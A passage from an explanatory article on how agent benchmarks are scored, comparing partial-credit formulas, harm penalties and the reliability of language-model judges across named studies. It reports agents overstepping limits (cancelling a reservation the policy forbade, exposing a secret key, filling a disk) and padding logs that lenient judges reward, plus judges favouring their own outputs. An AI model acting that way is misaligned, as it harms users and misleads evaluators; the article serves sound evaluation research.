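| Formula | The shop agent | The same agent without the Tea Tray | An agent that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, or product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average with completion bonus | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Gate-then-average | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

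*PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, rejected gate-then-average because it often gave no credit for real progress. In one example, an agent added a required circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place, and it would have scored zero. The revised formula still gives critical checks heavy weight, but failing one doesn't wipe out the credit earned on other checks.

A tree adds another choice because its branches can have different numbers of leaves. Suppose the builder gives each bar of the shop's chart its own check.

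| Branch | Checks passed | Branch score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Featured products | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Chart | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

In PaperBench, a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, all the way up to the root. With equal weights, the shop agent would score 0.61. If the featured products had twice the weight of the other branches, it would score 0.58. Averaging all six checks equally would give 0.5, because the chart's three bars would then make up half the score. Crediting only perfect branches would give 0.33.

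*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) reports the last two figures and the equal-weight average for its web tasks, along with the share of tasks in which everything was right. The difference between pooling and averaging can be large. One PaperBench rubric has 1,963 leaves and another has 69, so pooling all the leaves would have made the first paper count 28 times as much as the second, while averaging over papers gives them equal weight.

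### How the formula can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks. Agent A completes four and makes no progress on the other six. Agent B completes two and does half of each of the other eight.

| | All-or-nothing | Average | Average with completion bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A wins under all-or-nothing scoring, B has the higher average, and the two tie under the bonus formula. They tie only because the bonus is exactly half the score, so a larger bonus would put A ahead and a smaller one would put B ahead.

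*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 desktop computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records, emails and an old report. The first OSWorld used all-or-nothing scoring, which the new team considered too coarse for long tasks because an agent that makes no progress gets the same score as one that misses only a final verification step.

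Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have 27.25 checkpoints on average, and the grader compares the final state with all of them. Scripts determine most of the score, and judge models contribute 11.53%. *OSWorld 2.0* still reports the share of fully completed tasks as its main result, with the partial score next to it.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
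| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

The last column follows from the other two, since a completed task earns full credit. The first three models could send several actions at once, and the other two sent one at a time.

Opus 4.7 had a clear lead in completed tasks, 5 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.5, but its partial score was 0.6 points lower. That difference is too small to put GPT-5.5 ahead with any confidence, so the two are better described as tied on partial credit. Opus 4.7 lost its lead partly because GPT-5.5 earned some credit on more tasks. In the runs that the team analysed for behaviour, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7.

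Two months later, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported that its largest model completed 21.2% of tasks and had a partial score of 53.3%. Its completion rate was higher than Opus 4.8's by the equivalent of less than one task, while its partial score was lower.

### OSWorld-Pro's labels for every step

A final state shows which parts of a task are done, but not where the agent got stuck. In *OSWorld-Pro* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had people label the individual steps of an agent's run. The benchmark has 305 computer tasks and 2,814 subgoals, or about nine per task. A language model proposed the subgoals and people corrected them. The team kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones, such as opening a presentation, adding a slide, changing its title and saving the file.

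For every step in the log, an annotator answered four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on, if any?
2. Can the agent complete that subgoal in this environment?
3. Did the step make visible progress?
4. Did the step complete the subgoal?

A reviewer labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's work, then compared the two sets of labels. If they differed on more than 5% of steps, the annotator had to redo the task. The project produced 67,264 labels and took over 5,000 hours. Before any discussion, Cohen's kappa between annotator and reviewer was 0.94 for completion, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for whether a subgoal was possible.

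Labelling new runs by hand would be far too expensive, so the team tested judge models against the human labels. The best was GPT-5.6-Sol, which received each run in a single request, with up to hundreds of screenshots. It agreed with the annotators 94.1% of the time on whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% for the human reviewers. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, labelling only 5.1% of steps as aimed at something impossible, while people labelled 15.3%. The benchmark's scores avoid this weakness because human labels determine which subgoals count.

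Wang and colleagues then had this judge score 14 models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

Of the 14 models, Opus 4.8 has the best result in the first column and GPT-5.6-Luna has the best in the second. In the tasks they failed, Luna usually came close to finishing, while Opus 4.8 tended to stop making progress much earlier. If failed tasks have about as many subgoals as the rest, Luna left about 27% of the subgoals in its failed tasks undone, and Opus 4.8 left roughly 60%.

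This reversal is tentative, because each model had only one run and the gap of about ten tasks in the first column could be chance. The judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, also belongs to the same family as Luna. The team was reassured about favouritism because the judge placed four Claude models above itself, but that was in the first column. In the second, the top three models are all from the GPT-5.6 family. They may deserve those places, but a second judge from another company would make the result more convincing. The team couldn't get one to work because the other models it tried failed on such large requests.

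The judge's mistakes also matter more in the first column. If it had an independent 5.9% chance of misjudging each subgoal, it would get all nine right in about 58% of tasks. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the real figure should be higher, but the paper doesn't report it.

### Points for easy first steps

An agent that scores 0.5 may have done much less than half the job, because the first steps of a task are often the easiest. If the shop task gave one point for each of the seven reference calls, an agent that opened the report, set the dates, ran it and stopped would score 0.43, but the owner would have no answer, chart or featured products.

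The leaves of PaperBench's rubric check whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results matched those in the paper being replicated. PaperBench gives credit for the code so that scores rise gradually as agents improve.

| | Code written | Code run | Results matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
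| People with machine learning PhDs or studying for one | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The two models used different scaffolds, and the last row gives the best of three human attempts on only three papers. o1 matched none of the results, so its 24.4% does not mean it reproduced a quarter of a paper. Most of its score came from code that looked right to a judge, and Starace and colleagues say that nobody can fully establish whether code is correct without running it.

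*ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), which also tests agents on research, gives half the total score to carrying out the experiments, because that stage tests the paper's claims. Giving later stages more weight makes it harder for an agent to score well through preparation alone.

Some checks pass before the agent has done anything. The do-nothing agent scored 0.25 on the shop task's average because an untouched shop has no unwanted changes. A builder can find these checks by grading the initial state, then award the point for no unwanted changes only if the agent has also featured the right products. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the reviewers looked for checkpoints that rewarded shallow steps, and the many zero scores suggest that they removed most of them.

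### Criteria that depend on one another

An average counts every failed check as a separate failure. Suppose an agent's only mistake in the shop task is setting the dates to December, when three other products sold best. The answer is wrong, the January best sellers aren't featured, three other products are, and the chart shows the wrong figures. This agent loses all four points for one mistake, while the original shop agent made two unrelated mistakes and kept half the points.

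PaperBench has a similar rule. The agent must supply a script that runs all its code. Without one, every leaf about running code or matching results fails, however good the rest of the work is. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure finished replications, but it makes the score a poor guide to how much the agent got wrong. The order of the leaves roughly shows their dependencies, and Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics state them exactly in a graph.

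Teachers often deal with this by marking the later parts of an exam answer as if the earlier parts had been right. A grader could do the same by comparing the chart with December's figures, so that an agent that used the wrong month loses credit for the answer and the featured products but not for the chart. The builder would need a way to calculate the result that should follow from each plausible mistake, which is practical for a sales report but much harder for a research project.

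A failure that affects several items should sometimes lower the score a lot. *ResearchFlow-Eval* gives a zero to every item that relies on leaked answers or invented experiments, since such evidence cannot support a claim.

### Harm that disappears in an average

The four-check average deducts 0.25 for the Tea Tray, and it would deduct the same if the agent had featured 50 unwanted products. Adding checks for harmless successes reduces the deduction for a harmful action, which would fall to 0.05 if the task had 20 equal checks.

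*StateForge* (2026) includes the damage in the formula:

score = M / (N + U)

The score is M / (N + U), where N is the number of required changes, M is the number of those the agent made correctly, and U is the total weight of the changes it should not have made. The shop agent made all three required changes and unwanted changes with a total weight of 1, so it scores 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 on this part of the task. With fifty unwanted products, each of weight 1, it would score 3/53, or about 0.06. An agent that does nothing scores 0, so it no longer gets free points. The score is 1 only if the agent made every required change and no others.

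*MA-Bench* (2026), which grades plans written by language models, includes negative items for specific wrong moves and weights items by severity. It lets the score fall below zero because a floor at zero would give the same score to a plan with no merit and a plan that is also dangerous.

A stricter method is to cancel all credit if the agent commits a severe violation, such as deleting data without permission. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates 0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery from tool errors, then multiplies the result by 0 if there was a severe violation and by 1 otherwise. *SaaSBench* (2026), which has agents build business software, applies the same idea to parts of a task, scoring checks of logins and access rights as all-or-nothing while giving multi-step workflows credit in proportion to what works.

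*OSWorld 2.0* reports harm separately for some of its tasks. In one case, an agent uploaded a project as instructed but also exposed a secret access key in one of the files. In another, an agent with about 398 MB of free disk space downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Readers who look only at the leaderboard won't see these reports.

The right penalty depends on how bad the harm is. Multiplying the score by zero is appropriate when an agent has deleted a customer database. For the Tea Tray, which the owner can remove with one click, a deduction that grows with the number of unwanted changes seems fairer.

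### Progress that the agent later undoes

A grader can award points when the agent reaches each checkpoint or when the episode ends. Suppose the shop agent had noticed the problem with the Tea Tray and tried to fix it by clearing the featured flag from every product. A grader that awards points at checkpoints would still give credit for the three correct flags, even though the agent had later removed them.

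OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal as completed if any step completed it, even if a later step undid it. Its guidelines partly guard against this by giving an agent that starts again credit only for its last attempt. But an agent that adds the required slide and accidentally deletes it ten steps later still gets credit for it. *OSWorld 2.0* would give no credit for the slide, because it looks only at the final state.

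A scorer can reasonably give partial credit either for requirements met at any point in an episode or only for those that hold at the end. Credit along the way shows what an agent can do, but a score that describes finished work should use the end state, because that is what the user receives. Under either rule, some requirements need a check over the whole episode. *VibeLifeBench*, for example, includes checks that a limit is never reversed at a later stage after it is set.

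### Choosing between partial credit and all-or-nothing

One argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that many half-finished jobs are useless or worse. A traveller with a flight but no visa can't go on the trip, and may not get the money back. A shop owner whose sales chart has two wrong bars would have to check all of the agent's work to find them, which could take longer than drawing the chart. All-or-nothing scores are also easier to interpret. "Completed 20% of tasks" has a plain meaning, whereas the meaning of a partial score of 50% depends on how somebody divided and weighted the tasks.

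The argument for partial credit is that all-or-nothing scoring can't separate agents that complete almost nothing. Every model compared in *OSWorld 2.0* completed 0% of the tasks that take people more than 163 minutes. The best individual agent run listed in *PaperBench* scored 68%, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given every listed run a zero. Partial credit also shows differences sooner. Sonnet 4.6 completed only about four more *OSWorld 2.0* tasks than MiniMax M3, which could be luck, but its partial score was 19 points higher.

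This advantage can disappear among stronger agents. GPT-5.5 reached about the same partial score as Opus 4.7 with a quarter of the output, but Opus 4.7 finished more of what it started. Once agents complete a fair share of the tasks, completion rate may be a better way to distinguish them.

A company deciding whether to let an agent work unattended should look at the completion rate and any harm the agent caused. A developer trying to improve an agent will learn more from partial credit, especially if the benchmark publishes each part of the score separately. For instance, OSWorld-Pro's step labels show that only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8, so M3's developers would know to start with clicking.

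Someone who plans to finish the agent's work by hand needs to know how long the rest will take, which neither score measures. METR estimated this time at 26 minutes for a patch that had passed its tests. A task with 90% of its points could need one more click or a complete restart.

Since most benchmarks have several kinds of reader, it makes sense to publish both the completion rate and the partial-credit score, as *CAP* and *OSWorld 2.0* do. A score that blends the two is harder to interpret. The best model that Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3% with the completion bonus. Because they also published its completion rate of 30.3%, a reader can calculate that it earned 48.3% of the points overall and about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish. Without the completion rate, 39.3% could describe either an agent that finished 39.3% of the tasks and earned no points on the rest,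 or one that earned 78.6% of the points without finishing any task.

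## Using a language model as the grader

Benchmarks use a judge model to grade what a script cannot check, such as whether an agent explained a refusal clearly or whether a report's conclusions follow from its data.

A language model judge is more flexible than a script and cheaper than a person, but it can give the same wrong verdict every time. How far to trust it depends on its input, the question it must answer, how the grader combines its answers, and whether anyone has checked those answers against ground truth.

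### What the judge reads

A judge can find a mistake only if its prompt contains the evidence. The table shows which of the shop agent's two mistakes a judge could find, depending on what its prompt contains.

| The judge reads | Tea Tray featured | Two wrong bars |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | No | No |
| The final answer and the reference answer | No | No |
| The whole log | Yes, from the seventh call | Yes, by comparing the eighth call with the sales report |
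| The final list of featured products, the chart's numbers and the expected values | Yes | Yes |

The judge's task is easiest in the last row, where it only has to compare two short lists. With the whole log, it has to find the problem among everything else the agent did. The choice of input matters a lot, since in Mohammadi's refund desk experiment the same model went from useless to perfect on four types of fault once it could read the steps.

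Cutting a long log to save money can remove the line needed to grade it. Im found an example in a setup where a model had to approve each change before a customer-service agent made it. The model read only the 20 latest messages, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one episode, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it saw no confirmation of the status. In the retail tasks, 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters.

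Some relevant evidence isn't in the log. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that only read what they receive from judges that gather evidence themselves, for instance by opening files, querying a database or running code. The survey compares five judges of the second kind on three benchmarks and finds uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly measured preferences between answers, and extra evidence probably helps more when the judge must decide whether a program runs.

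A cheaper option is to have a script collect the facts and put them in the prompt. The shop's grader could query the list of featured products and include it in an ordinary judge's prompt. But once the script has the list, it can also do the comparison, so that part of the task no longer needs a judge.

### What the judge has to decide

The simplest method is to ask the judge whether the agent completed the task. The judge must then work out what the requirements are and how much each one matters. The alternative is to write down the requirements and ask the judge about each one separately.

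Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, use this method for the tool-use benchmarks τ²-bench and ToolSandbox. They rewrite each task's goals as short notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The judge reads the log with one note at a time and decides whether the agent met that goal. The judge doesn't need access to the database, so it works across benchmarks without new code, but it also can't detect anything the log leaves out.

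The notes, like end-state checks, have to cover what should not happen. Otherwise, nothing in them would prompt even a perfect judge to mention the Tea Tray.

Some graders score on several levels instead of yes or no, with a description of the behaviour that earns each level. In ClawTrack, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, one task asks the agent to reconcile a month's sales across three files. To get the highest score for checking its results, the agent must, among other things, confirm that matched and unmatched records add up to the total. An agent that prints its results but makes no explicit check gets a lower score. A judge can look for those actions in the log, but if it were only asked "Did the agent check its work well?", it would have to set its own standard.

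ClawTrack's judge scores four qualities of a step in one response, which costs less than four separate calls but lets one overall impression affect all the scores. The prompt includes a warning that the four scores should rarely be the same.

The grading program should also check the judge's arithmetic. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave two judges a marking scheme with a maximum score for each item. On one item worth at most 5 points, the judges awarded between 13.3 and 14.5 on average. A single line of code can reject such a score, and it's safer to have code apply the weights and add up the total too.

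### Combining several answers

Judges can give different answers to the same question, so many graders ask several times. Chong and colleagues take a majority vote on each note. They also use the individual answers to measure how unsure the judge is. If zⱼ is the share of runs in which the judge says the agent achieved note j, and there are n notes, then:

expected score = (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n

variance = (z₁(1 − z₁) + … + zₙ(1 − zₙ)) / n²

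Suppose a judge grades the shop episode five times on four notes. It always passes the answer and the three featured products, always fails "no other product is featured", and passes the chart in three of the five runs. The pass rates are 1, 1, 0 and 0.6, so the expected score is 0.65 and the variance is 0.24/16 = 0.015. A majority vote passes the chart and gives 0.75, but the correct score is 0.5. A reviewer who saw the variance would have had a reason to check the chart, where the runs disagreed, but the majority vote hides that disagreement.

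Voting reduces only the errors that change from run to run. If a judge has an independent 20% chance of error each time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10% of the time. But if the judge is wrong because the evidence isn't in its prompt, it will probably be wrong in all three runs. The three verdicts then have zero variance, so low variance does not show that a verdict is right.

### A judge that is consistent and wrong

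Im measured both repeatability and correctness on the same episodes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini acted as customer-service agents on 90 of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, producing 2,160 episodes. Four graders then scored every episode:

- The benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final database and the required actions.
- A GPT-4.1 mini judge that read the conversation and tool calls.
- The same judge with the company's policy document added.
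- Im's two-fact check, which uses no model and passes an episode if the agent changed data when, and only when, the task called for it.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. A judge that passed every episode without reading it would have agreed on 53.4%, the share that the benchmark passed. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the benchmark works out to about 0.07.

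In nearly all the disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the benchmark. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark marked as failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark marked as passed. Im also cites Advani's (2026) separate study of 9,876 τ²-bench logs, in which judges were poor at picking out failed episodes, scoring at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

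The benchmark's own scoring can be wrong, so Im and a colleague each labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any grader's verdict. They recorded whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone. They then met to settle their disagreements.

In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a change that it should have refused. The GPT-4.1 mini judge passed 10 or all 11 of these episodes, depending on whether it had the policy and the full log. In one of them, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, but the conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it.

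Im then tried stronger judges on the 120 episodes, all with complete logs. The sensitivity and specificity in the table refer to whether the request was handled correctly, and are calculated from Im's estimates for the full set of episodes. The last two columns are counts from the sample, in which people judged 55 episodes correct in all three respects.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
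|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 11% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 100% | 11% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 23% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 92% | 21% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 70% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 26% | 100% | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact check | 97% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 80% | 84% | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker judges, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol far too strict. With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures. Testing it only on bad episodes would not have revealed this problem.

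These differences greatly affect the final score. According to the human labels, the agents handled about 57% of requests correctly. The score would have been about 94% with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader and about 15% with Sol and the policy. With Sol but no policy, it would have been 57%, but only because the correct runs marked wrong and the wrong runs marked correct cancelled out.

The two-fact check did surprisingly well for something so simple, and no judge was significantly better at identifying correctly handled requests. But its perfect record on the 11 episodes with forbidden changes is partly due to how Im defined them. Im counted an episode only if people judged the agent's decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, and the check tests for exactly the second condition.

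The agent made the wrong decision about changing data in 53 episodes. The check caught 24 of them, Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. In most of the episodes the check missed, a change was needed, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The check would also pass the shop agent, because the task called for changes and the agent made some.

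No grader was much use for judging whether the agent had followed the policy. Calling every episode compliant would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, and no grader did better. The human labels are also least reliable on this question. The two annotators' kappa was 0.31 even after they had agreed on clearer criteria and tried again, compared with 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

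The study is also limited because all its judges came from OpenAI and it included only 11 forbidden changes. Even if a judge caught all 11, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would extend to 28%. But the main result doesn't depend on small differences, because a judge that passes about nine in ten incorrect episodes is unusable as a grader, however consistent it is.

### When correctness isn't visible in the text

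Scripts make mistakes too. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) used expert labels of 1,302 web-agent episodes to test 12 judges and the benchmarks' own scripts. The experts recorded whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. The scripts counted too few successes, whereas Zhu and colleagues estimated that WebArena counted too many, so scripts can err in either direction. When a judge and a script disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

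Scripts have a much clearer advantage on some tasks. DataClawEval has 100 data-engineering tasks in which an agent writes and runs code to transform company data. Each task has its own script, which checks the resulting data and how the agent worked. Meng and colleagues turned each script's marking scheme into a prompt and had GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the work of one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, three times. The judges could read the work but couldn't run it.

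| | Scripts | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 74.3 | 82.1 and 84.4 |
| Credit for exploring the data | 46.6% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Credit for checking its own results | 42.4% | 80.6–82.5% |

The paper's most striking claim is that the judges more than tripled the score for the agent's process, from 22.2 to about 75. This comparison seems to mix two scales. The scripts' scores of 52.1 for the finished product and 22.2 for the process add up to the overall 74.3, so 22.2 must be points towards the total. The judges' figures for GLM 5.2, 90.4 and 76.0, must be percentages. The judges' scores were too high, but by much less than a factor of three.

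The judges failed most clearly on streaming queries, which process events as they arrive and group them by time. Whether such a query works depends on how it behaves while running. The judges gave 0.17 to a query that the script scored at 0.92, and 0.90 or more to two others that it scored at 0.17. These errors partly cancelled out, so the judges' average for streaming tasks was only 6 to 8 points too high, and comparing averages alone would have made the judges look roughly right.

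The judges' scores also varied from run to run. The standard deviation for a single task averaged 6.35 points for GLM 5.2 and 1.99 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Although DeepSeek varied less, its overall score was further from the scripts' score.

Meng and colleagues treated the scripts' scores as the truth. This is reasonable for data that a program can check row by row, but less convincing for the agent's way of working, because how much exploration is enough is partly a matter of opinion. Some of the gap between the scripts' and the judge's scores for the way of working may come from a strict script rather than a lenient judge.

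### Two judges that agreed closely with people

ClawTrack's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scores every step of an episode on whether it serves the goal, avoids waste, uses the available information and checks results. To test the judge, Wu and colleagues had three experts score 50 steps from 25 tasks, using the same written levels. Over these 200 scores, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts' average was 0.851, close to the 0.874 among the experts. In 87% of the cases where the judge and the experts differed, the gap was at most one level.

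Agreement was lowest, at 0.829, on whether the agent had checked its results. That is still high, and far higher than for the DataClawEval judges on a similar question. It probably helped that ClawTrack's levels describe what counts as a check in each task.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in situations where two values conflict, such as loyalty and fairness, and measures which one their actions favour. A language model judge scores the agent's behaviour on a list of questions written for each task, with descriptions of what earns 0, 1 or 2 points. Three psychologists also scored 100 episodes without knowing the judge's scores. The judge's score matched theirs exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 questions. It also identified which value the agent favoured, or that there was no clear favourite, in 92 of the 100 episodes.

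The judge's most common mistake was to give 2 points where people gave 1. Im found a stronger form of the same leniency. The instructions may have contributed, since the psychologists had to choose the lower score when in doubt. A builder could give the judge the same rule and test whether its scores move closer to theirs.

Dong and colleagues also ran the judge five times on fixed episodes, and its scores for individual questions were identical 94.8% of the time. This judge is slightly less repeatable than the GPT-4.1 mini judge that passed nearly everything, but much more accurate at its own task.

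### Why the results differ

The four studies gave their judges very different work.

| Study | What the judge decided | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im | Whether an agent had handled a whole request correctly | Human labels for 120 episodes | 58–74% agreement, depending on the judge |
| Meng and colleagues | A score for a data-engineering job | Scripts that checked the output of 100 jobs | 8–10 points too high on average, with large errors on single tasks |
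| Wu and colleagues | The quality of one step | Human scores for 50 steps | Kappa of 0.851 |
| Dong and colleagues | Whether a described behaviour appeared | Human scores for 1,080 questions on 100 episodes | 91.8% exact agreement |

The two favourable studies asked narrow questions and described the possible answers. Im asked for a single verdict, so the judge had to work out which rules applied and whether the agent had followed them. But specific criteria can't fully explain the difference, because the judges in DataClawEval also had a detailed marking scheme.

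Those judges lacked evidence. An agent's log shows whether it looked up a document or favoured one colleague over another, but a reader can't always tell from a query whether it returns the right rows. The forbidden changes fall between these two cases. The judge could see the cancellation, but to know that the change was wrong, the judge had to find the right rule and compare it with details from earlier in the conversation.

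The studies also measured different kinds of agreement. In ClawTrack and Agent-ValueBench, people and the judge used the same rubric, so the results show that the judge applies it as people do, but not that it measures the right thing. ClawTrack's step scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with success on the task, so even a judge that scored every step correctly would not reliably predict task success. Im's annotators followed their own labelling guide, which was not given to the judge.

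The number of scores can overstate the sample size. ClawTrack's 200 scores come from only 50 steps, and a judge that misreads a step may get all four scores for that step wrong. Agent-ValueBench's 1,080 questions similarly come from 100 episodes.

High agreement on single questions can also hide errors in whole episodes, as with OSWorld-Pro's subgoals. If disagreements were independent, Agent-ValueBench's judge and the human raters would agree on all 11 or so questions in only about 40% of episodes.

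None of the four studies varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. It seems reasonable to trust a judge most when it looks for a described behaviour in a log it can read in full, and least when it must predict what a program would do.

### Length, order and the model's own work

Judges also have biases unrelated to the quality of the work. Researchers can measure some of them by damaging a good answer and asking a judge to choose between the original and the damaged copy. This requires no human labels, as long as the change makes the answer worse.

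*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge in four languages. KC altered answers by removing or shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names, or repeating sentences to add length. KC gave the model each pair of answers in both orders.

| Language | Chose the undamaged answer, ignoring ties | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
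| English | 81.5% | 63% | 3 of 40 times |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 10 of 40 times |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 7 of 40 times |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 7 of 40 times |

Moving the good answer to the other position changed how often it won by at most 9 percentage points, so the judge didn't strongly favor either position. But swapping the order changed the verdict on 37% of the English pairs. Testing only whether the judge favored the first answer would have missed most of this instability. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. A judge that grades one episode at a time doesn't have this problem because there is no order to swap.

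Padding fooled the judge in a minority of cases, and the differences between languages are too small to rely on with 40 judgements each. The test used only 10 original answers per language. It also used only one model, which can run on a laptop, so a frontier model might do much better. KC also combines the results into a single reliability score and reports a 23-point difference between Hindi and Swahili, but its table gives 0.714 and 0.550, a difference of 16 points.

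An agent's log can be padded with unnecessary steps or a long account of checks that prove little. DataClawEval's judges seem to have rewarded such padding, since Meng and colleagues found that the judges gave credit for visible attempts without confirming that the results were right. KC defines nine ways to damage an agent's log, including wrong arguments, invented tool calls and repeated steps, but reports no results for them.

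A model may also favour its own outputs when grading. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), whom Im cites, documented this bias in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The bias is a serious problem for any benchmark that also ranks the model it uses as a judge.

It is harder to establish that judges give higher scores to models from their own company. Wu and colleagues regraded the same episodes with four judges from three companies. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.81, and the correlation was highest between the two Gemini models, at 0.87. They concluded that the rubric, rather than the choice of judge, determines the scores.

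That is probably mostly right, but correlation is a weak test of favouritism. If a judge added a few points to every agent from its own company, its scores could still correlate strongly with other graders' scores. ClawTrack's default judge is a Claude model, and Claude models take the top two places on its text tasks, so the same doubt applies as with OSWorld-Pro's GPT judge. A better test would compare the average score each judge gives each company's agents.

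### Testing a judge before using it

A builder can find most of these problems with a few hundred labelled episodes or fewer:

1. Choose episodes that include plenty of failures, so that a judge that passes everything can't look accurate.
2. Have at least two people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and measure how often they agree. If people can't agree on a criterion, rewrite it before blaming the judge.
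3. Report sensitivity and specificity separately, next to the results of a grader that passes everything and of any simple script that fits the task.
4. Plant faults in some correct episodes, as Mohammadi did, and pad others with useless steps.
5. Run the judge several times on the same episodes to measure its repeatability, and report this separately from its accuracy.

The test result applies only to the exact judge that the builder tested. Adding one document to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt would have cut the reported success rate from 57% to 15%, and a new model or a shorter log could have a similar effect. So the builder should keep the labelled episodes and rerun the test after every change.

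Rerunning the judge is cheap. Im paid $6.96 to have Sol judge all 120 episodes twice with the policy and twice without it. Most of the cost is the human labels, which can be reused for every later version of the judge.

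## Preparing images, audio, video and documents for automatic grading

The shop agent's chart is easy to check because the call that drew it lists the three numbers. But agents often deliver reports, slide decks or recordings, and the log may not include a similar summary of their contents. Before a grader can evaluate one of these files, it has to confirm that the file is usable and convert it into a form that a script or judge model can read. Every conversion leaves something out, and the grader can't find faults in the parts that are missing.

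### Checking the file itself

A script can do the first checks, which don't require interpreting the content. It confirms that the file is in the required location, isn't empty and opens without an error. It should identify the file type from the contents rather than the name, since an agent can save plain text as `sales.xlsx`. It can also check a picture's dimensions, a recording's length and whether the recording has any sound.

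The grader also has to distinguish a file from a message about one. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, saves the agent's closing message as a text file so that the judge can read it. The prompt instructs the judge to treat this file only as a transcript, never as something the agent delivered. Without this instruction, an agent might get credit for writing a report that it had only described in its message.

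The way to count pages depends on the file format. A PDF has a fixed number of pages, and a PowerPoint file contains a separate part for each slide, so a script can count both exactly. A Word document's page count depends on how the program that opens it lays out the text. Singh and colleagues have the judge convert Word documents to PDF with LibreOffice, a free office suite that sometimes produces slightly more pages than Word would. If the result is exactly one page over the limit, the judge treats it as a borderline pass. This avoids failing documents because of layout differences between the two programs, but it also passes some that are a page too long in Word.

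A file can pass all these checks and still be wrong. *VisCodeBench* (Nguyen, Elton et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 2,672 requests for charts. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 produced an image for almost every request, but the data in its charts scored only 0.68 to 0.81 for similarity to the reference data, depending on the source of the requests.

### What each conversion loses

| Conversion | What it keeps | What it can lose |
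|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Words and numbers | Charts, colours and layout |
| Reading a spreadsheet's stored results | Calculated values | Formulas, and any value that no program has calculated yet |
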